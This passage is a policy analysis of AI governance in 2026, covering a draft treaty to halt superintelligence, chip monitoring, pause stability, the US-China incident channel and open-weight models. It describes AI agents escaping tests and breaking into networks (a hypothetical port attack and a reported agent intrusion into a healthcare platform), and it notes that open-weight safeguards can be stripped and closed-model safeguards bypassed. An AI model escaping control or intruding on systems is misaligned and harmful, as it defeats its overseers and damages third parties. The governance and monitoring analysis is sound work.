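The procedure is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Because the Council acts by consensus, each would have to agree to a challenge inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a suspected state has no right to refuse such an inspection, although Scher notes that no member has ever requested one. Under the draft, both powers would receive everything the technical body learned and would run their own intelligence operations, so either might well discover that the other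 was cheating. If the accused country then blocked the Council from acting, the other could impose sanctions by itself or attack a nuclear-armed state. The drafters cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but those strikes also left inspectors unable to monitor Iran's uranium.

A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Members could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. The drafters recognise from North Korea's example that such rules may not stop a determined government. They also mention the option of switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

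### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing any such treaty into three tasks: making sure monitored chips are used within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that someone has kept back. They think the first two are manageable. If inspectors doubt what a declared site is doing, they can have it switched off. New chips are fairly easy to track because one company makes the most advanced lithography machines and three make the specialised memory.

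The third task gets much harder as clusters shrink. In the table below, the training times and deadlines come from the MIRI draft, and the detection prospects come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitored by | Prospect of detection if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very good |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Good, mainly by satellite |
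| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Much worse, because it resembles other commercial buildings |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Poor, because nothing outside gives it away |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not assessed |

The timetable is more realistic than the treaty text, which gives governments only 120 days to gather in every cluster above the limit.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below. Smaller sites are also harder to pick out from electricity records because there are many more of them. Only 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are thought to use more than 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts.

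Sales records can fill part of the gap. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If those were as fast as H100s, one per cent of them could reach the treaty's training limit in just over a day. The MIRI drafters estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

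Deliberate concealment makes all of this harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They base their estimate of what satellites can find on a single public study, so intelligence agencies may do better. They also leave out legal, commercial and political questions, including how China would confirm that American police had searched properly.

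If inspectors tracked all new chips, hidden stocks would shrink as old chips failed. But the draft's ban on designing better chips would also slow the rate at which hidden chips become obsolete.

### Checking what researchers do

A research ban is harder to verify than a chip limit, since a few people with a small cluster can start developing a new training method. Scher cites a finding that developers worked out about half the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. The draft lets anyone keep the equivalent of 16 H100s unmonitored. A secret project would need more chips later, because many ideas that work in small tests fail in large models.

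Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective against secret projects. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, by contrast, would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. AI programs could read all their code and report only what looked like forbidden research, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to be sure that the programs had seen everything and hadn't been tricked. Staff from several divisions could also regularly sign statements that no banned work was under way. This would cost little, but Scher doesn't expect it to stop a highly competent violator.

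Inspectors could also review the training methods used at monitored sites. A secret laboratory might discover a better method on a few chips and then need a large cluster to exploit it. If it used a declared cluster, inspectors would see a method that was not on the approved list and could ask where it came from.

Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and guesses that criminalizing the work would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. Automating the research would make a ban less effective, because a secret project could then run with chips, a capable model and hardly any staff. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban.

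### How long a pause could hold

A pause that works at first may become unstable later. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Gan, an economist, built the model to test a proposed US-China pause from 2035 to 2040, but the same problem could affect MIRI's treaty.

Each country can pause or secretly keep racing. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If monitors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts its programme and both get 1.0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Karnofsky thinks misdescribes the real AI race.

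Cooperation can hold only if monitoring is good enough to make cheating unprofitable and cheap enough that both countries will pay for it. Let *m* be the rate at which monitors detect cheating, in findings per month, and *w* the number of months in which a response would still be in time. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so cheating does not pay if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*))

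This means *m* must be at least 0.383 ÷ *w*. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and a joint pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 6.89 months.

For a secret advance by the follower, *w* is the time it would need to catch up with the halted leader, which is 12 months when the pause begins. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but both keep installing chips, and in the model total compute doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore has more compute and closes the same gap sooner. Catching up takes 8.6 months if the project starts after one year of the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9 of the pause, the burden of adequate monitoring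 outweighs the value of cooperation.

| Change to the baseline, one at a time | Cooperation can hold until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The response takes two months to organise | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

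These effects cannot be added together. Matched safety research makes the pause more valuable by lowering the assumed risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. With cheaper monitoring, month 31.8 only marks where the model stops applying, because too little of the planned 36-month pause is left by then for a cheater to catch up.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the months are not forecasts. The model also assumes that the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, which is why the follower takes so long to overtake a leader that has stopped. And it treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, even though in the same scenario the leader would still reach the final milestone first. With the scenario's own risks in place of the ones Gan chose, a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time,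 and cooperation at the baseline cost is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the threat to restart is not believable.

A government that feared extinction would also want much better monitoring than the model requires. At the start of the pause, the minimum level of monitoring catches only 32% of cheats in time. By the same formula, catching 90% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for.

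Even if these numbers are inexact, growing stocks of chips shorten the time for a response. Under MIRI's draft, the Council could partly remedy this by limiting how many AI chips the world makes each year. Slower growth would leave more time to respond, but Gan takes the growth of compute as given and does not calculate how much a limit would help.

### Three alternatives to a halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a halt with three other strategies. Both also helped draft the treaty, and their ratings of the strategies are judgements rather than measurements.

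| Strategy | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threatened sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Light regulation is the easiest to carry out and brings economic benefits soonest. Barnett and Scher doubt that it can last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armed forces. In a national project, the US government would race to build advanced AI and then control its development worldwide. It could impose safeguards on everyone and keep the technology from terrorists. But it would have to stay ahead of China without provoking a war, make its own systems safe quickly, and prevent its leaders from using those systems to seize power.

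The third alternative relies on deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Countries hold back because each expects its rivals to sabotage any project that might upset the balance of power. This needs little cooperation, but each country must be able to monitor its rivals' progress and damage their projects. Leading laboratories would need security that stops terrorists but not rival governments, which is an odd standard to aim for. A mistaken or excessive attack could start a war. Sabotage would become harder if frontier AI no longer needed thousands of chips in one place.

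The low risks in the first row seem to be those of a successful halt, though Barnett and Scher call a halt difficult to implement and not a complete strategy. A halt is also less distinct from deterrence than it appears in the table, since the draft treaty also relies on threats of sabotage. The treaty's advantage is that countries would have inspections and agreed rules to guide them before they carried out a threat.

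### Objections and the drafters' replies

The drafters accept that no government is ready to sign. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, because even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable in any other field. This may be too hopeful, given Karnofsky's view that many of the people involved do not mind the risk. The drafters also sketch a gradual route in which the United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, then move to confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and only later agree on limits.

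A long halt would also delay medicines and other benefits of more capable AI. The drafters acknowledge this, but reply that current and specialised systems would remain available and that the alternative is a gamble with everyone's lives. In a 2023 survey, 38% of researchers from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task. The drafters' reply is persuasive to anyone who shares that estimate and expects the treaty to remove most of the risk, but decades without better AI would be a very large sacrifice to someone who puts the risk at a small fraction of 1%.

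The drafters would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had a record of success over many years. Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. The drafters disagree, because early systems might not be able to solve the problem and nobody could be confident of their help unless they were already aligned. The treaty has no end date, and relaxing it would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either could prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a fear that the other would win a new race.

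The objection about power is that governments could abuse a system that gathers the world's AI chips, inspects training and tracks researchers. Scher names political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the dangers. The drafters reply that the present course is worse, since one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They would limit abuse by defining each power narrowly, requiring several countries to share control, and making the system more open. Their comparison is fair, but it offers little to the treaty's other members, who would have to give up the means of building advanced AI under rules that the United States and China could rewrite without them.

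### What AI developers asked for in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In one sentence, the signatories ask the US government to back international work on technology and governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Willison, 2026). By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed it, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

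The signatories worried about AI that automates AI research. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* quotes their warning of "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They also acknowledged that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow development.

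The request is much weaker than MIRI's treaty. It calls for the means to slow AI down, with no compute limit, research ban, penalty or date. People who oppose a halt could sign it, and Amodei signed it although he opposes a pause. It is closest to the preparations that MIRI wants governments to start now, which include verification research and pilot projects.

Some of that work has begun. Amodo, a company that builds such equipment, responded to the statement with *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The response gives examples of claims that outsiders might one day be able to check, such as that a model doing AI research inside a company is the same one that passed its safety tests. Amodo has a commercial interest in the idea, and its pilot system is still only a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

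## The US-China incident channel and dialogue of 2026

Any verified slowdown would need the consent of the United States and China. In September 2026 their governments took the much smaller step of agreeing on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel gives anyone a right to inspect a data centre or check whether a warning is true.

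US and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says this was mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the talks, rather than institutions with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. A new president might have dropped his predecessor's project anyway. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the two sides also had different aims, with China seeing the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, and the United States treating them as a specialised matter of national security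 and technology.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. However, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the talks could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, Quartz (2026) reports.

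The talks took four months to arrange. In August, two sources told Reuters to expect them in mid-September, but a White House official said there was no such plan, according to GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*. At the end of that month, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that before any "substantive" discussion, the United States must prove that its AI companies are subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits (Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026)).

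Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng finally discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, Wallstreetcn reported. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the consultations as candid and constructive, and Bessent called them "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

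now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent told CNBC the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI incidents and would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. He hoped they would reach a common view of the main risks, including non-state hackers and AI agents that escape control. He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and said that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked. In July, however, the companies' own employees had told his government that none could risk slowing down alone.

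Xi's state visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. That day the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also noted that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day.

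ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts together, and they are almost identical. The most obvious difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for all AI. Washington's "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore the same as Beijing's "AI Dialogue", and its name does not mean that the talks cover only the superhuman systems that MIRI's treaty would prevent.

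China's foreign ministry also said that the two countries' armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the incident channel, though an AI incident that looked like a military attack might involve both.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out the American aims, saying that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI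 chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

### What came of the November round

It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. Xi and Trump discussed AI on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more coordination against AI's security risks and that Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation. This Chinese account mentions no session of the dialogue and no working channel. On 24 November, the Chinese outlet Caixin ran an article by Gilad Abiri on what the two sides should discuss next, with a photo caption that still described the next round as set for that month.

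Bessent claimed one result, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But Bessent first said that the agreement covered "any military decisions", then spoke of "major" actions and operations, which would leave out most of what armed forces do with AI. Xinhua reported that Xi said AI must always remain under human control, but its account does not mention an agreement about the military.

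| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Announced 25 September | Announced 26 September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Announced 25 September | Announced 26 September |
| Next round | "By November" | "In November" |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent expected it (10 November) | Not in Xinhua's reports of the September agreement or the Shenzhen meeting |
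| Humans in military decisions | Bessent said the leaders had agreed (20 November) | Xinhua reports only a general call for human control |

Both governments have publicly backed only the items in the first three rows. An American official's account of a private meeting may well be accurate, but Beijing could later deny a promise it never announced.

### What an alert is for

Through a channel like this, one country could help the other protect itself, for example by telling it which security hole a runaway AI agent is exploiting. It could also prevent retaliation by telling the other country that nobody ordered an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that because the major powers distrust each other deeply, they could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

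The second use makes the channel valuable even to two governments that agree on little else, because neither wants to start a conflict over an accident. Scott Singer, an analyst quoted in ThePrint, says both are motivated to manage a cross-border crisis well.

An alert is only an incident report from one state to another, and the recipient has to take the sender's word for it. The sender can report only what it knows. OpenAI did not notice its agent's June intrusion into an Australian healthcare platform until August, so no channel between governments could have carried a warning in June.

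The basic terms were still not public two months after the announcement. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough and what each side would tell the other. By 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments may have settled some of these terms in private. If they have not, an incident like the following one would expose the gaps.

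### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose an American developer called Larkspur is testing an unreleased model. At 1 a.m. on a Saturday in Washington, 2 p.m. in Beijing, its agents escape from the test and break into a Chinese port's network, and the cranes stop working.

| Time since the break-in | What happens | Unanswered question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | The cranes stop, but nobody is hurt | Is this serious enough to count? |
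| 1 hour | The port informs Chinese officials, who see an attack from American servers | Can Beijing use the channel to ask what is happening, or only to give warnings of its own? |
| 8 hours | Larkspur's staff notice that the agents have escaped | Must Larkspur tell the US government, and how quickly? |
| 10 hours | A US official hears about it | Which agency decides whether to send an alert? |
| 12 hours | The alert reaches Beijing at 2 a.m. on Sunday | Who reads it, and can that person reach someone able to delay a response? |
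| 13 hours | Beijing asks for logs and details of the model | What must Washington hand over, and what may Beijing do with it? |
| The following week | The port wants compensation, and Beijing wants proof that the agents have stopped | Who investigates, and can anybody order Larkspur to end its tests? |

Existing laws cover some of these questions poorly. Chinese cybersecurity rules would give the port an hour to report a sufficiently serious incident. California's law, if it applied at all, might give Larkspur 15 days to report to the state's emergency office. The US executive order of June 2026 lets the federal government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release, but only if developers volunteer them. The US government might therefore hear about the incident from the Chinese government before it heard from Larkspur.

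The channel is hard to staff. Bessent led the negotiations for the American side, but he has a small staff and his department has little experience with AI. The government's largest group of experts in testing frontier models is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI works with the leading developers by voluntary agreement and cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak; in April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. The security agencies have more power but know less about how to test models.

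China has a similar problem. At least half a dozen ministries and agencies have a claim to the subject, and Asia Society finds that none is clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of frontier AI. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap". In both capitals, the people who would understand Larkspur's logs lack the authority to hold back a counterattack. A duty officer who could phone both the experts and the officials with that authority would help narrow the gap, but each government would first have to decide who those people are.

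Even a prompt alert over a well-staffed channel might not persuade anyone, because a government that had ordered the attack on the port would also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese analysts think an accident and an American operation equally likely, and believe that Washington would send the same alert 90% of the time in either case. Their estimate of the chance of an accident then stays at 50% after the alert. Now suppose the alert includes detailed logs, and the analysts believe that Washington would supply them 90% of the time after an accident but only 10% of the time after a deliberate attack, because logs of an accident would be hard to fake. Their estimate then rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%.

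Similarly, if Washington had told Beijing about the agents before the cranes stopped, the Chinese analysts would have had good reason to believe the warning, since attackers rarely warn their targets. Larkspur's eight-hour delay therefore took away the chance for a credible early warning, in addition to allowing eight hours of damage.

The logs would also reveal what Larkspur's unreleased model can do and perhaps how to copy its methods. Karnofsky's imagined agency faces the same dilemma with every warning about a dangerous capability, except that here the recipient is the sender's main rival. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on a short list of facts that every alert must contain, such as which servers the agents used and when someone shut them down.

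### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

Some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Ruhl (2024) had already made the comparison in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published in Lawfare. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet diplomats in Washington had to send urgent messages by telegraph, and their ambassador later recalled hoping that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl. The two governments agreed on a direct link in 1963.

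The link used a pair of teleprinters because written messages are easier to translate accurately, and operators tested it around the clock. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying towards the ship and why. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. But the hotline could not change what either government wanted. President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but the Soviet army stayed for nine years.

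Johnson could explain the flight because he commanded the aircraft. In an AI incident, a private company would hold the equivalent facts, and the president might know less about what happened than the victim. Leaders using the hotline also didn't need to define an incident, because they could send a message about anything. A channel that lower-ranking officials use every month would need clearer rules.

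The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a closer model for such rules. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other at close range, and some had collided. Under the agreement, captains could no longer simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. They had to signal their manoeuvres, and both navies had to give notice of exercises that could endanger shipping. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met each year to review them.

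Historians generally count the agreement as a success. Dangerous encounters became less common, and naval officers stayed in contact through some of the worst years of the Cold War. But it did not prevent deliberate confrontations. In 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

The agreement worked without inspectors because both crews could see what had happened. That is rarely true in AI, where the only full record of an incident may be on the developer's own computers. But AI companies could follow simple rules of conduct, as captains did. The two governments might, for instance, require developers to mark the traffic of agents under test, so that a victim could identify the source at once. Agents trying to hide might remove the marks, but many runaway agents would probably leave them in place.

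China and the United States already have arrangements of this kind between their armed forces, with mixed results. They agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea. China cancelled a meeting in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. Beijing has sometimes treated communication as a favour, withholding it when relations are bad, which is when an AI channel would matter most.

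*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, nevertheless takes those maritime talks as its model. It proposes a coordinating group and several subgroups that would bring together technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, and consult after each incident. This arrangement would answer several of the questions that Larkspur's escape raises. It would also give officials on both sides a reason to get to know one another before a crisis, which an emergency line alone would not do.

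### Turning a goal into a checkable claim

A few days after the Shenzhen meeting, scholars from the United States, China and other countries published a joint paper on verification, which the channel does not include. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could give each country more confidence that the other was keeping its safety commitments, and so allow them to cooperate on more risks. The 12 authors draw on earlier cooperation to explore the possibilities and limits of verification.

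Rival countries have worked together on verification before, with mixed results. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods of estimating an explosion's size. A treaty limiting such tests, which the two countries had signed in 1974, finally came into force in 1990. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and they gave a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. That cooperation collapsed in 1999 after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs, even though the joint work had posed little risk to either country's secrets. Washington now accuses Chinese companies of copying American AI models, so joint research on verification could collapse in the same way.

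Shih and colleagues examine how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. Bessent's hope that both countries will test advanced models before release shows why this matters. As it stands, nobody could say whether China or the United States had broken such a promise. A checkable version might read: "Before any customer used a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, an outside laboratory gave it test T, and it passed." A verifier would then have to establish several separate facts:

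- which models each country has trained above that threshold;
- whether the laboratory really ran test T and reported the result honestly;
- whether the model that customers use is the one that the laboratory tested;
- whether any customer had access before the test.

Because the promise refers to "any customer", it does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, such as the one Larkspur's agents came from. Replacing "any customer" with "anyone outside the test team" would fix this, but verifiers would then need access to the company's internal records.

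Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they consider complementary. For the claim about test T, oversight might mean that officials visit the laboratory, read its records and interview its staff. A proof might be a cryptographic record showing that the tested and released models have the same weights, without revealing those weights. Infrastructure might mean chips or network devices that record which model a data centre is running. Oversight could begin soonest but depends most on people being honest. The other two approaches could protect secrets better, but each country would want assurance that the other had not tampered with the equipment.

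For this reason, Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust, since each would be suspicious of a device designed only in the other. They say that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. The paper does not commit either government to anything, but its mixed authorship is some evidence that specialists from rival countries can work on the problem together.

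### Whether rivals can share warnings

ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both presidents have rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to slow AI down, but they disagree about rules. Trump said in September that he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", according to Mills, and The Straits Times attributes his reluctance to add guardrails to a wish to preserve the US lead. His officials have also rejected global governance of AI at the UN. This position makes some sense for an American government that thinks it is ahead, because common rules would restrain the leader most, especially if its rival cheated.

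Xi has repeatedly called for coordination and human control, and China supports a global framework. These calls commit China to little as long as they contain no limits that anybody could check. Still, according to Singer, the Chinese side doubts that the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, which is a reasonable concern given the break-ins of 2026.

Many analysts want the two governments to go further. Abiri thinks the talks should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited sharing of information on emerging threats and on tests for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading human control. The Center for American Progress wants the talks to address the pace of frontier AI development, because people need time to learn how to control AI. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, expects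 less but told Reuters that jointly monitoring safety incidents would be an important start, according to ThePrint. Tsinghua CISS sees encouraging signs that the two countries are beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety, and urges both governments to move quickly and with a clear purpose.

Others doubt that the relationship can support even this. A former US diplomat writes in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier talks turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues, but still favours trying. Sceptics could also point to events around the Shenzhen meeting. Washington restricted chips just before it, and on his return Bessent called for keeping the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

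Sceptics have a weaker case against warnings than against other kinds of cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union ran a hotline while they aimed thousands of nuclear weapons at each other. A short message that an attack was accidental reveals little, and both sides gain if it prevents retaliation.

Sharing test methods is riskier, because a good test for hacking ability also shows developers what to aim for. The US executive order makes the government's main test of this kind secret, so American officials could not easily show it to China. Asia Society suggests starting with biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, where neither country wants other groups to gain new abilities. It expects a lasting arrangement to take at least a year or two to build.

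The emergency line need not wait that long. The two governments could each name an office that answers at any hour, agree on what a first message must contain, and send regular test messages, as the hotline's operators did. Trump and Xi will have another chance to settle these details when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

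## Open-weight models, which anyone can run

In the Larkspur example, a company could switch off the escaped agents and hand over their logs. Suppose instead that a criminal group had downloaded an open-weight model and used it to attack the port. The model's developer might know nothing about the attack and could not stop it. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have a company to question, and an alert between them might contain little more than a guess about who was responsible.

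### What a monitor loses

A developer that keeps its weights private can watch how customers use its model, ban those who misuse it, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses all these options when it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. Outsiders will see a usage log only if the person running a copy keeps one and shares it. The reporting laws in Europe and California put the duty to report on developers, who may never hear about an incident involving somebody else's copy.

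Users who have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards too, by reversing the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), refused none of the hacking and risky biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards of closed models from xAI and Google, but those companies can fix a closed model for all its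 users at once.

A monitor might not know which model was behind an incident, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

Governments have good reasons not to ban open weights outright. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and no supplier can change or discontinue the model. Researchers, including some at AISI, also need weights for certain kinds of safety work.

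### What remains visible

A monitor could still collect information in four places:

- Release: the developer announces the model, so everyone knows what it is and when it became available.
- Hosting platforms: sites such as Hugging Face can count downloads, label adapted versions and remove a model. They cannot see who runs it afterwards or delete existing copies.
- Cloud providers: they know who pays for the chips, though usually not what the customer is computing.
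- Large clusters: electricity use, satellite images and chip sales can reveal them, whichever model they run.

Release is the only one of these points where a monitor could act before the model spreads. The platforms also have many models to watch. Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models, according to *Open source*, a news digest from AIAIAI.FYI.

Open weights do help monitors in one way, by letting them test a model without the developer's consent. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, both examined GLM-5.2. An international body could do the same for every important release, and countries that distrusted its results could repeat the tests.

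### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It put the gap on its index of general ability at eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the same month, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind.

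Hacking ability matters more to a monitor than the general average. AISI found in the summer that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent estimate, from October, which is that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

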